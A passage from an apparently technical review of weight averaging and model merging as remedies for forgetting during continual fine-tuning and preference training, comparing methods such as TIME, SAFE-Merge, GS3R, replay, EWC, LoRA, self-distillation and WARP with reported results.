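The same count explains why the model forgot less at α = 1/t. The five later updates have shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 1.45 full updates, compared with 2.5 at α = 0.5. The drawback is that the newest tasks get the smallest shares. On Russian, the last language, the model got 15.5% of words wrong at α = 1/t, compared with 12.5% at α = 0.5 and 11.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

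### The TIME experiments

Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) ran the main systematic test of all three choices in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, using a framework they call TIME. They trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on 41 datasets, which they mixed together and divided into 20 tasks with equal computing budgets. They measured how much general ability the model kept using another 22 datasets, which it never trained on. The combined score is the geometric mean of the results on the two groups of datasets.

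They first ignored the order of the tasks, training a separate copy of the original model on each one and merging all the copies in a single step. Seven merging formulas, from plain averaging to methods that discard small or conflicting weight changes, gave similarly poor results. They then tried to improve this one-step merging by replaying earlier tasks and by giving recent checkpoints a larger share of the merge.

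| Procedure | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|
| One-shot merging | 54.6 |
| One-shot merging with replay | 58.2 |
| One-shot merging with replay and recency weighting | 58.9 |
| One model trained on each task in turn, with replay | 59.1 |

An equal average over 20 tasks keeps only 5% of each update, which is consistent with the low score of one-shot merging. Replay accounts for most of the improvement. The 0.9-point gap between 58.2 and 59.1 is weaker evidence for recency weighting than it appears, because when Udandarao and colleagues repeated one of their other procedures three times, its combined score had a standard deviation of 0.96. Giving more weight to old checkpoints did worse than favouring recent ones, as expected when the goal includes learning the new tasks.

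They next used plain weighted averaging to test eight combinations of which weights to start each task from and which to release. Using the moving average for both gave the best balance of new learning and general ability. More elaborate averaging formulas then made little difference. Their scores on the new tasks differed by less than the variation between repeated runs, although general ability varied somewhat more. The main results were the same when each dataset was treated as its own task.

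Udandarao and colleagues tried models with 62 million to 1.4 billion weights and found that larger models benefited more from repeated averaging. With it, the larger models learned the new tasks about as well as with ordinary sequential training and kept more general ability. The best α depended on the amount of training per task. A large share for the new weights worked best when training was short, and a smaller share when it was longer.

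The same scheme still did best on a series of 50 tasks. For 100 tasks, the paper gives conflicting rankings. The scheme is first in the main text and a figure caption, but third in the appendix because it had lost too much general ability. The appendix ranks first a scheme that starts every task from the original model. This ranking is plausible. When every task starts from the original model, the updates' shares in a moving average add up to at most 1, so the average can never be further from the original than the longest single update. There is no such limit when each task starts from the average. Udandarao and colleagues also reused the α that worked best for 20 tasks, which was probably too large for 100.

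These results all come from vision-language models, and training could draw on two million pretraining examples at every step, which many developers don't have. Averaging also hasn't always worked this well with CLIP. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey, notes that an earlier study, TiC-CLIP, merged successive models in a similar way and got limited gains compared with replay.

### Long series of updates in language models

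In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tested starting from the averaged weights in language models. They continued training GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights, on text from ten domains that recurred in random order. Before each averaging step, the model trained on a fixed number of consecutive batches from one domain. They averaged the optimiser's running records in the same proportion as the weights. The score is the average fall across all ten domains in bits per token, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

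With 512 batches from one domain at a time, ordinary training gained 0.386 bits. Averaging at α = 0.6 raised the gain to 0.463 bits, while multiplying the learning rate by 0.6 instead raised it only to 0.412. With one batch from a domain at a time, ordinary training was best. Averaging therefore helps most when the model trains for long on one kind of data, which is also when it is most likely to forget the others.

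Repeated averaging also helped with fine-tuning. Baumann and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model on four kinds of puzzle and counted a puzzle as solved if any of four attempts was right. In supervised training with 32 batches at a time, α = 0.4 raised the average gain from 30.4 to 41.5 percentage points. GRPO worked best with α = 0.6, but each averaging step recovered little lost ability on the other puzzles. This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting in the first place.

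In SFA's own four-task stream, a lower learning rate removed most of the advantage of SFA, which averages weights during training. Baumann and colleagues have stronger evidence that averaging can help even when the learning rate is tuned. They trained a model with 360 million weights on 200 books, one after another, and averaged after each book. The gain on other books was 12.1% larger than with ordinary training at the best learning rate they tried. The averaged model used a learning rate 2.5 times as high but kept 40% of each update, so its effective rate was the same. The two procedures are equivalent to a first approximation, but averaging retains more of the effect that early steps have on the gradients of later steps. At the lowest learning rate, averaging reduced the gain, presumably because the updates were already too small.

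These models are small, and none of the scores measures abilities outside the stream of new data. The scheme also works only if each update is short enough. Baumann and colleagues found no serious barrier along a long supervised fine-tuning run, but averaging Qwen2.5 base models with the coding models later trained from them gave very poor results.

Starting from an average might also make the next task harder to learn. Wang and Deng (2026), in *Revitalizing the Beginning*, trained image models from merged weights and found that the slope of the loss changed direction unusually little on the way to the next task's solution. They interpret this as a sign that the merged model is in a flat region where training progresses slowly. This evidence is indirect, and the GPT-2 experiment suggests the opposite. When trained on 512 batches at a time, the models that started from averages learned each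 new domain better than those trained without averaging, probably because training on earlier domains had damaged them less.

### Merging models that arrive one at a time

In continual model merging, the person combining the models doesn't control their training. Different people fine-tune the same original model on different tasks, and the finished checkpoints arrive one by one. Fine-tuning therefore can't start from the average, the choice that worked best in TIME. *Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem so that each step may use only the current merged model, the new checkpoint and the original model. The memory needed therefore stays the same however many models have arrived.

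According to *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging* (2026), the first methods mostly used moving averages or added up the updates. A running average with α = 1/t gives all tasks equal shares without storing their checkpoints, but after 20 tasks each share is only 5%. Adding all the updates at full size avoids this dilution but keeps moving the model further from the original.

Tang and colleagues look for a middle way in geometry. Fine-tuning updates for different tasks are usually almost at right angles to one another. If T such updates each have length d, their sum has length d√T, so dividing by √T instead of T brings the merged model back to a distance d from the original. Each of 20 tasks then keeps about 22% of its update. In practice their method works as follows:

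1. Subtract the original weights from the newcomer's to get its update.
2. Break the merged model's accumulated change in each weight matrix into separate directions, ranked by strength (a singular value decomposition).
3. Remove the parts of the new update that act along the strongest of these directions, and make what remains exactly perpendicular to the accumulated change.
4. Add the two together and rescale the result to the average length of the updates so far.

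This protects earlier tasks, but the original model's general abilities also need protection. Qiu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Merge*, estimate which individual weight changes endanger them, without using any data. For the entry in row i and column j of an update Δ, the risk is

R_ij = (ΔP_orig)²_ij − (ΔP_new)²_ij

P_orig picks out the input directions that the original weight matrix uses most, and P_new picks out directions that matter to the new task but not to the original matrix. A change is risky if it mainly affects the P_orig directions. SAFE-Merge keeps the least risky changes (30% to 50% of them in the smallest CLIP model tested) and sets the rest to zero. It then fits a small correction to the entries it kept, which restores some of the new task's update while avoiding directions that earlier tasks use.

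To test the risk estimate, Qiu and colleagues ranked the changes by its first term alone and merged the updates from eight tasks. When they kept the safest half of each update, accuracy on three general image collections stayed close to the original model's. When they kept the riskiest half, accuracy dropped sharply. Both versions kept the same number of changes, so the difference came from which changes were kept.

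*Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation* (Shin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the fading of early tasks instead. After ten merges, an ordinary method treats the ten tasks as a single unit, which has to share the available directions with the new task. Each merge also distorts the earlier updates again. The paper's method, GS3R, stores a small record that lets it reverse the last distortion. It then sorts the recovered directions by task, using the fact that directions from the same task are at right angles to each other, while those from different tasks may not be. Finally, it gives every task an equal number of directions and merges them again.

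The table compares these methods on the same sets of image tasks with a small CLIP model. NUFILT is an earlier method by some of the researchers behind SAFE-Merge. The last column shows accuracy on the three general collections after 20 tasks, where the papers report it.

| Method | 8 tasks (%) | 14 tasks (%) | 20 tasks (%) | General (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1 | 56.9 | 55.6 | 58.8 |
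| Adding all updates at full size | 62.0 | 46.4 | 34.2 | 10.1 |
| Plain average | 66.3 | 65.4 | 61.1 | – |
| Tang and colleagues | 75.5 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 53.1 |
| NUFILT | 83.6 | 78.0 | 71.0 | 44.5 |
| SAFE-Merge | 83.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 54.9 |
| GS3R | 82.7 | 78.7 | 72.7 | – |
| One model fine-tuned on each task in turn | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.6 | – |
| A separate model for each task | 90.4 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 44.4 |

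Adding the updates at full size left the model far worse after 20 tasks than it was before the first. The newer methods did much better. At 20 tasks, SAFE-Merge beat NUFILT by 2.5 points on the merged tasks and by more than 10 on general images, but SAFE-Merge was still 16 points behind a collection of separate models.

Ordinary sequential fine-tuning also beat Tang and colleagues' method on eight tasks, and on 20 tasks with the largest CLIP model (77.7% against 76.0%). Fine-tuning needs each task's data when that task arrives, but merging isn't necessarily better for a developer who has the data.

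These gains don't necessarily contradict the TIME finding that the merging formula hardly matters, because TIME tested mostly older formulas, which also perform similarly in the tests by Tang and colleagues. The newer methods were designed for updates trained separately, each starting from the original model. Such updates are more likely to conflict than updates that each start from the last average.

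Wang and Deng found that three existing methods lost between 3.2 and 6.2 points when storage limits prevented them from keeping all past models. The test used ten tasks made from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renderings of objects. GS3R's extra record increases storage by about half in the small CLIP model. With a compressed record, GS3R needs only 5% more storage and still reaches 70.9% at 20 tasks.

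There is less evidence on models that produce text. Qiu and colleagues merged five language tasks into Flan-T5, a small language model. SAFE-Merge scored 84.1% on those tasks, compared with 84.4% for NUFILT. On three other tasks, SAFE-Merge scored 75.3%, compared with 73.9% for NUFILT and 75.0% for the original model. They tried only one task order, so such small differences are hard to interpret.

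Shin and colleagues merged four tasks into LLaVA-1.5, a model with seven billion weights that answers questions about images. The compressed version of GS3R scored 2.9 points higher than NUFILT, but part of the lead came from one task's scoring. On that task, merged models often added extra words to a correct answer, and the scoring software marked the answer wrong. With a more tolerant rule for that task, both methods scored 72.7%. Adding up scaled-down updates, one of the simplest methods, scored 63.8%.

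## When does averaging fail, and what are the alternatives?

Averaging two checkpoints can produce a model far worse than either, as happened with the 4B Wolof model. Harmon and colleagues tried averaging on three released 7B models: Qwen2.5 Coder, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3. They gave the older weights a share of 20% or 80%. Both OpenThinker models are reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5 Instruct, which was the older checkpoint in their averages. The table gives their MMLU scores in percent, corrected for guessing.

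| Newer model | Older model alone | Average, α = 0.2 | Average, α = 0.8 | Newer model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B | 66.1 | 67.3 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 64–68 | 31.7 | 24.9 | 64–67 |

(The paper gives two slightly different totals for each OpenThinker3 endpoint.)

With OpenThinker, the average at α = 0.2 slightly beat both of the models it combined. At α = 0.8, however, the mathematics score was 63.1%, below the older model's 65.3% and the newer model's 72.1%. Averaging failed with OpenThinker3, producing models that often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. The newer model scored 81.1% in mathematics, but the averaged models scored only 27.0% at α = 0.2 and 12.6% at α = 0.8.

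For the coding model, the total score over all benchmarks hardly changed at α = 0.8, from 54.0% to 54.8%, but the averaged model lost 9.5% of the answers and gained 10.0%. A developer who chose α by the mean score would have seen a small improvement and missed the lost answers. The paper describes the two original models as Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5 Coder, but there is some doubt about this because their scores in nearly every category match those it gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5 Coder and its instruction-tuned version.

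Harmon and colleagues suggest two explanations. They averaged only two checkpoints, while earlier work often merged eight or more, and their checkpoints may have been unusually far apart. The first explanation is weak, because averaging two checkpoints worked for the larger Wolof models and for OpenThinker itself. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) also reports that averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning worked across several models and tasks.

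Distance between the checkpoints is a more plausible explanation, although Harmon and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. They also averaged the coding pair along an arc instead of a straight line (spherical interpolation), which lowered the total to 48.8% at α = 0.8 and 44.4% at α = 0.2. The arc and the line almost coincide when checkpoints are close together, so such a large difference suggests that these were not close.

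### A cliff instead of a slope

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, of 22 merges of two to eight models, fifteen scored no more than one percentage point below the base model. The other seven either scored more than ten points below it or became extremely bad at predicting text. The quadratic argument predicts a less abrupt change, with damage growing smoothly with distance.

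The paper proposes a warning score that a developer can compute before merging:

c√(Ī/K)

K is the number of models, Ī measures how strongly their weight changes interfere in the feed-forward layers, and c sets the scale. Five of the seven destructive merges exceeded the chosen threshold, but none of the harmless ones did. With the threshold fixed, 12 of 14 predictions made before testing were correct. Because K is in the denominator, the formula gives some support to the idea that merging more models is safer if the interference stays the same.

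*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion by studying combinations of tasks that fail under every merging method, even though all the models share a base. Collapse correlated strongly with how incompatible the tasks' internal representations were, and hardly at all with measures of conflict between weights. The two results may concern different failures, since some merges might break because the changes are too big and others because the tasks' representations are incompatible. Neither score can replace testing the averaged model.

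Song and Zheng describe two repairs for averaging models without a common ancestor, whose hidden units are in unrelated orders. Sequential training seldom needs either repair. The first matches the units by what they do, an assignment problem that standard algorithms can solve, and then reorders one network to fit the other. The second rescales the averaged network's internal signals, because averaging can distort them even after the units match. Neither repair can help if the two networks rely on fundamentally different features.

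### When two tasks want different answers

Some tasks call for different responses to the same prompt. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) created such a case using a Gemma model with one billion weights. They trained one copy to grade how harmful a medical prompt is, on a scale from 0 to 3, and another to refuse harmful prompts. Then they merged the two copies in equal shares.

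| Model | Correct grades (%) | Refused attacks (%) | Answered harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |

The averaged model kept nearly all of the refusal behavior but almost none of the grading ability. Three other merging methods did no better, giving the correct grade at most 12.9% of the time. Random grading would be correct about 25% of the time, so the merged models were mostly not giving a grade at all.

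The two weight changes were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity of 0.011), so they did not cancel out. But the refusal change was four to five times as large in every layer, probably because its dataset had 262,000 examples and the grading dataset only 9,000. To test this explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on 9,000 examples. The plain average then refused only 58.8% of attacks and still graded just 10.5% of prompts correctly.

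Unequal size is therefore at most part of the explanation. Another part may be that averaging halves the weight change from grading training. The original model almost never gave a grade, and half of that change may be too little to make it do so regularly. Averaging the grading model with the original would test this, but the experiment did not include that control or any mixing share other than one half.

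### Losing safety in a merge

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that merging a single unsafe model with safe ones can make the merged model unsafe. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel et al., 2025) warns that a merge can become unsafe even when every component is safe. It cites Hammoud et al. for this, but their main result involves one unsafe model, so the stronger claim has less support than the later paper suggests.

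Averaging two models could damage their safety training even if ordinary test scores look fine. If the models learned to refuse requests through different weight changes, their average contains only half of each change. Roy and colleagues describe safety training as a small and highly structured change to the weights, which might not survive being halved.

The AlignMerge method starts from a model that is already safe. It looks for weights close to those of the specialised models, but penalises moving in directions that matter to safety and letting a measure of alignment fall below a set level. In tests on five model families, it improved that measure and reduced toxic output, with no loss of helpfulness or reasoning compared with the best specialised model. The reduction in toxicity is better evidence than the improvement in the alignment measure, which the method directly optimises.

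Averaging an old checkpoint with a new one can make the new model safer or less safe, depending on which of the two is safer. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* averaged safe models with fine-tuned versions that had lost some of their safety, which restored some of it without extra safety data. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with base models that had no safety training. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic output fell to around the base model's level, about 43% to 60%, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat.

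### Replay

Other remedies work during the new training. Replay mixes old examples into the new data, so the loss also rises when a gradient step damages an old ability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends taking 5–10% of the fine-tuning data from the pretraining data. *MSSR* (2026) describes replay as particularly practical for language models because it changes only the data and combines easily with other methods. In the SFA experiments on mathematics and law, a small amount of replay matched or beat averaging.

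Getting the data is difficult because developers who release a model's weights rarely release its training data, as *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out. The paper replaces the missing data with similar text and adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers close to its original ones. This combination reduced forgetting without making fine-tuning less effective.

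Replaying substitute data can also work poorly. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 on text based on Brazil's official clinical guidelines, and for replay added an equal amount of FineWeb, a public collection of mostly English web text. With the smaller of two training sets, replay reduced the average drop on other tasks from 1.9 points to 1.4. But it also lowered scores on two tests from the training domain, from 69.6% to 63.8% and from 66.3% to 65.6%. The benefit was even smaller with the larger training set. Replay data made up half the mixture, far more than is usually recommended, which may explain why it lowered the domain scores so much.

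### Penalties on moving the weights

A weight penalty discourages training from changing the weights at all. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes the penalty larger for weights that matter more to the old task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_j F_j(θ_j − θ_old,j)²

F_j is the Fisher information of weight j on the old task, and λ sets the overall strength. EWC is closely related to Fisher-weighted averaging. If the new loss is quadratic and its curvature in each weight equals that weight's Fisher information, the minimum of the EWC loss is exactly the Fisher-weighted average with λ = (1 − α)/α. EWC has the advantage of letting training adapt to the penalty when the loss is not quadratic. But it needs old data to estimate F_j, and it has to store one more number per weight.

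A plain penalty replaces every F_j with 1, so it needs only the old checkpoint. One might expect it to do the same as a plain average, but it doesn't. Along a direction in which the new loss has curvature s, a plain penalty lets the weights cover a fraction

s/(s + λ)

of the distance to the new solution. With λ = 1, that is 90% where the curvature is 9 and 10% where it is 1/9. The weights move where the new task needs them to and mostly stay put elsewhere. A plain average covers the same fraction α in every direction.

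The earlier example with two weights shows how much this can matter. Its losses were x² + 0.1y² for the old task and 0.1(x − 1)² + (y − 1)² for the new one. An equal average had a loss of 0.275 on both tasks, and weighting by curvature reduced it to 0.09. Adding a plain penalty of 0.32(x² + y²) while training on the new task moves the weights to about (0.24, 0.76), where both losses are about 0.115. That is most of the improvement from curvature weighting, without using any information about the old task's loss. The example favours the plain penalty because the two tasks depend mainly on different weights. When both depend on the same weights, a plain penalty protects the old task only by limiting learning on the new one.

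Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, prove that plain penalties help in linear regression. When tasks come in random order, a well-chosen fixed penalty improves the earlier bound after k tasks from about 1/k^(1/4) to (log k)/k. A penalty that grows over time improves it to 1/k, which no method can beat in the worst case. They also note that plain penalties often do about as well as Fisher-weighted ones in practice.

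### Smaller steps and fewer of them

Stopping early has nearly the same effect as a penalty. In the linear model, N gradient steps with learning rate η cover a fraction

1 − (1 − ηs)^N

of the distance in a direction with curvature s. Ten steps cover 89% of it if ηs is 0.2, and 10% if ηs is 0.01. Levinstein and colleagues prove the same improved bounds for limited steps as for penalties. Lowering the learning rate also makes this fraction smaller, which helps explain why it was such a strong rival to SFA.

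*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends learning rates of 1 to 5 millionths and at most three passes through the data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) adjusts the rate during training according to the loss. It keeps the training objective unchanged, on the grounds that playing down difficult examples also holds back learning when the task depends on them. Neither approach requires old data or a second copy of the model, so a lower learning rate is a sensible baseline for comparing other remedies.

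### LoRA

The weights that LoRA adds form a low-rank change to each frozen weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are thin matrices. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, B and A together have about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Removing LoRA's added weights restores the original model exactly, as reloading a saved copy would. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that the model can still forget while the added weights are active.

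The restriction often reduces forgetting as well, though the model also learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on four tasks in turn. Forgetting was 24.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7% with LoRA, but ordinary fine-tuning ended with higher average accuracy across the tasks, 64.8% against 59.3%. In separate runs with BERT, a similar model, EWC gave 15.5% forgetting and 67.0% final average accuracy, while LoRA gave 0.6% and 59.5%. A model that learns less of each task has less to forget, so the forgetting score alone overstates LoRA's advantage.

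LoRA is a good choice among methods that train few weights. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared it with five others, and LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. But it is not reliably better than full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. In the Brazilian healthcare experiment, LoRA lost 6.0 points on other tasks, compared with 1.9 for full fine-tuning, and scored lower on both clinical tests.

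### Distillation from the model itself

In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher for the version in training. The loss is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ KL(π_teacher‖π_θ)

Here π_teacher and π_θ are the two models' output probabilities on the new training examples, so the method needs no old data. It penalises changes in the model's outputs but lets the weights change freely. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, the KL divergence on new prompts predicted forgetting better than weight changes did, which may explain why this could work.

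In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared self-distillation with several other remedies. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known from the start. For self-distillation, they first trained the model for one pass on known facts to teach it the question format, then used that version as the teacher. The table shows each method at its best or chosen settings.

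| Method | Old facts still correct (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay (a pull towards zero) | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Plain penalty towards the teacher's weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1 | 1.0 |

The model had peaked at about 93% on old facts, so ordinary fine-tuning lost 15 points and self-distillation about 2. EWC could keep 86.9%, but only with a penalty so strong that the model learned less than half of the new facts. EWC was also at some disadvantage because the researchers lacked the pretraining data and had to estimate the Fisher information from a sample of known facts. Freezing everything except the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which is acceptable when the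 aim is to teach a format or style.

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference between similar names. They taught the model a million invented places, each with a country. Accuracy on known facts fell by 38 to 41 points when the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and by about 4 points when they were random codes. A weight penalty limits how much the weights change, regardless of which old facts the changes affect. Plain averaging has the same limitation, though the comparison did not include it.

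Self-distillation also reduced forgetting on ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below the highest value reached in any run, while self-distillation left it 1.7 points below. Both models followed instructions about equally well. The accuracy test used only 229 facts, so each fact counts for about 0.4 points.

Self-distillation requires the teacher to process every training example, which adds computing time and memory. The teacher also has to be good at the new format already. When Kaplan and colleagues used the original model as the teacher, the student learned new facts more slowly and did worse on old ones. In a more compute-intensive kind of distillation, the model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher scores them, which adds the benefits of on-policy training. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting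 via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* notes that this method works poorly when the model is very unlikely to produce a useful answer.

No experiment here compares all the remedies, and their rankings change with the task. What they require is easier to compare:

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint averaging | The old checkpoint and test questions | Part of the new skill; very little computing | Old abilities, if loss stays low between the checkpoints |
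| Replay | Old data or a close substitute | Extra training examples; sometimes slower learning | Abilities that the replayed examples use |
| EWC | The old checkpoint and old data | A copy of the old weights and an importance value for each | Weights that matter to the old data |
| Plain weight penalty | The old checkpoint | A copy of the old weights; some new learning | All weights equally |
| Lower learning rate or fewer steps | Nothing extra | Slower or weaker learning | Weights that the new task hardly uses |
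| LoRA | The original model | Often some new learning | The saved model fully, its behaviour only partly |
| Self-distillation | A frozen teacher that knows the new format | The teacher's computing and memory | Answers to prompts like the new ones, and related knowledge |

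## Does averaging protect a model's abilities during preference training?

Preference training can make a language model more helpful while making it worse at other things, such as translating or understanding a passage. Researchers call this loss of general abilities the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reported it in InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF, and tried to reduce it by replaying pretraining text. Averaging avoids the need to choose what to replay, which is hard because almost anything the model learned in pretraining may be at risk.

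### Better behaved, worse at reading

The most thorough early test came from Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data, on chat conversations and then trained it to be helpful and harmless. For most experiments they used a simple form of RLHF called rejection sampling:

1. The current model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts.
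2. A reward model, the network that predicts human preferences, scores the answers.
3. The developer fine-tunes the current model on the best answer to each prompt, then repeats the process with new prompts.

Over ten rounds, the reward rose while reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

Lin and colleagues compared endpoint averaging with early stopping, two penalties on moving the weights, LoRA, distillation from the starting model, and a moving average. Every method reduced forgetting but lowered the reward. For a given reward, endpoint averaging preserved more of the old abilities than nearly all the other methods. It also beat a KL penalty when Lin and colleagues switched to PPO, a more complicated reinforcement learning method.

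The choice of remedy affects reading scores much more than common-sense accuracy. In the charts in the conference version of Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), reading scores range from about 11 to 18 on a 100-point scale, while common-sense accuracy ranges only from about 53.8% to 55.2%.

Two details of the comparison may favour averaging. To test the remedies that act during training, Lin and colleagues collected the best answers from a completed run and retrained the starting model on them. These answers were stale because they were not generated afresh during retraining, and Chen and colleagues found that stale answers can cause much more forgetting than fresh ones. Lin and colleagues also did not compare averaging with a lower learning rate, although their main experiments used the highest of the three rates they tried.

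They had the pretraining data, so they could also test replay. They mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Replay did better than averaging on reading but worse on common sense and translation. They attribute this to the replayed text covering too little of the original 1.2 trillion tokens. (The paper gives the coverage as 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another, but its token counts give about 0.13%.) The SFA experiments on mathematics and law were an easier test of replay, because the researchers knew which skill they wanted to keep.

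### Features that both tasks use

The quadratic argument explains why an average can keep most of two abilities. Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which averaging can improve both. Suppose each of two models relies on n clues, or features, any of which may fail. If the models do similar tasks and have n_o features in common, their equal average is as accurate as a single model with

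2n²/(n + n_o)

features. With 20 features each and none in common, the average performs like a model with 40. With 10 in common it performs like a model with about 27, and with all 20 in common it gains nothing. The gain also disappears if the tasks have no possible answers in common, because one task's features are then no use for the other.

This theorem is about a very simple classifier, so it is only an analogy for a language model. It does suggest a testable prediction, that averaging the early layers should help most. Those layers tend to represent basic things such as words, which a model uses both in reading tests and in helpful conversation.

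Lin and colleagues split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time, leaving the others as they were after preference training. Averaging the first group raised both the reward and the scores on old tasks, and the result held for DPO and PPO. The simple quadratic argument cannot explain the higher reward, because it assumes the new weights are already the best for the new task. One possible reason is that the old and new tasks share features. Another is that preference training changed the early layers too much, so any move back toward the old weights would have helped.

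### A mixing share for each group of layers

If layers respond differently to averaging, a single α for the whole network is probably not the best choice. Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), the method that Lin and colleagues propose, gives each group k its own share:

θ_avg,k = (1 − α_k)θ_old,k + α_kθ_new,k

The developer fixes the mean of the shares at a chosen α, which is meant to hold forgetting roughly constant while searching for shares that increase reward. To find them, the developer has the preference-trained model write answers, takes about 2,000 of the highest-scoring ones, and adjusts the shares until the averaged model gives those answers a high probability. The search needs no data from the old tasks.

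With three groups, HMA gave a better trade-off than a plain average. Six or nine groups also beat the plain average but did slightly worse than three, because the extra groups raised the reward at the expense of reading. Tuning the shares on one old task may do little for others. When Lin and colleagues chose 26 separate shares to maximise reading scores, common sense hardly improved.

They also applied HMA to two released 7B models trained with DPO. The win rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged better than its own.

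| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| With HMA | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| With HMA | 11.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Every score went up, but most rose only slightly. The table doesn't include the models from before DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the ability lost during DPO was recovered by HMA.

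Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 as a default that reduces the alignment tax without hurting the reward. Under their formula, this would discard four fifths of the weight change from preference training, and the quadratic argument predicts that only 36% of the gain would survive. They may have switched conventions for α, so it would be safer to test a range of values before relying on 0.2.

### Three averages in one procedure

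At Google DeepMind, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used averaging at three points in the preference training of Gemma 7B. Their starting point is the usual objective for RLHF, which is to maximise

reward − β KL(π_θ‖π_anchor)

The anchor is normally a frozen copy of the model from before RLHF, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near it. A weak penalty lets the model drift and exploit flaws in the reward model. With no penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps. A strong penalty, however, stops the reward from rising. WARP is designed to avoid this trade-off in three stages.

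A moving average of the model's own weights, updated with α = 0.01 at each step, replaces the frozen copy as the anchor. This average trails the model by roughly 100 steps, so it prevents sudden changes but lets the model change a lot over 9,000 steps. In the experiments, it led to higher rewards than a frozen anchor did.

**Merging separate runs.** Two copies of the model train independently on the same prompts in different orders. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes they make to the starting weights, and Ω is the angle between these changes, the merged model is

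θ_merged = θ_start + (δ₁ + δ₂)/(2 cos(Ω/2))

A plain average would divide the sum of the two changes by 2. Ramé and colleagues found that the changes are nearly at right angles, even though both runs pursue the same reward, so their spherical average divides by about 1.41. As with the rescaling that Tang and colleagues use, the merged model ends up about as far from the start as either run, instead of closer to it. The spherical average scored a higher reward than either run, with a slightly higher KL. The plain average had a lower KL but raised the reward less.

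Finally, WARP averages the merged model with the starting weights, usually giving the merged model a weight of α = 0.3. By the quadratic argument, this should keep about half of the gain on the new task with 9% of the forgetting. Ramé and colleagues did find that the KL fell proportionally faster than the reward as α decreased.

The result becomes the starting point for another round of all three stages. This method of starting each update from the last average also worked best in the TIME experiments.

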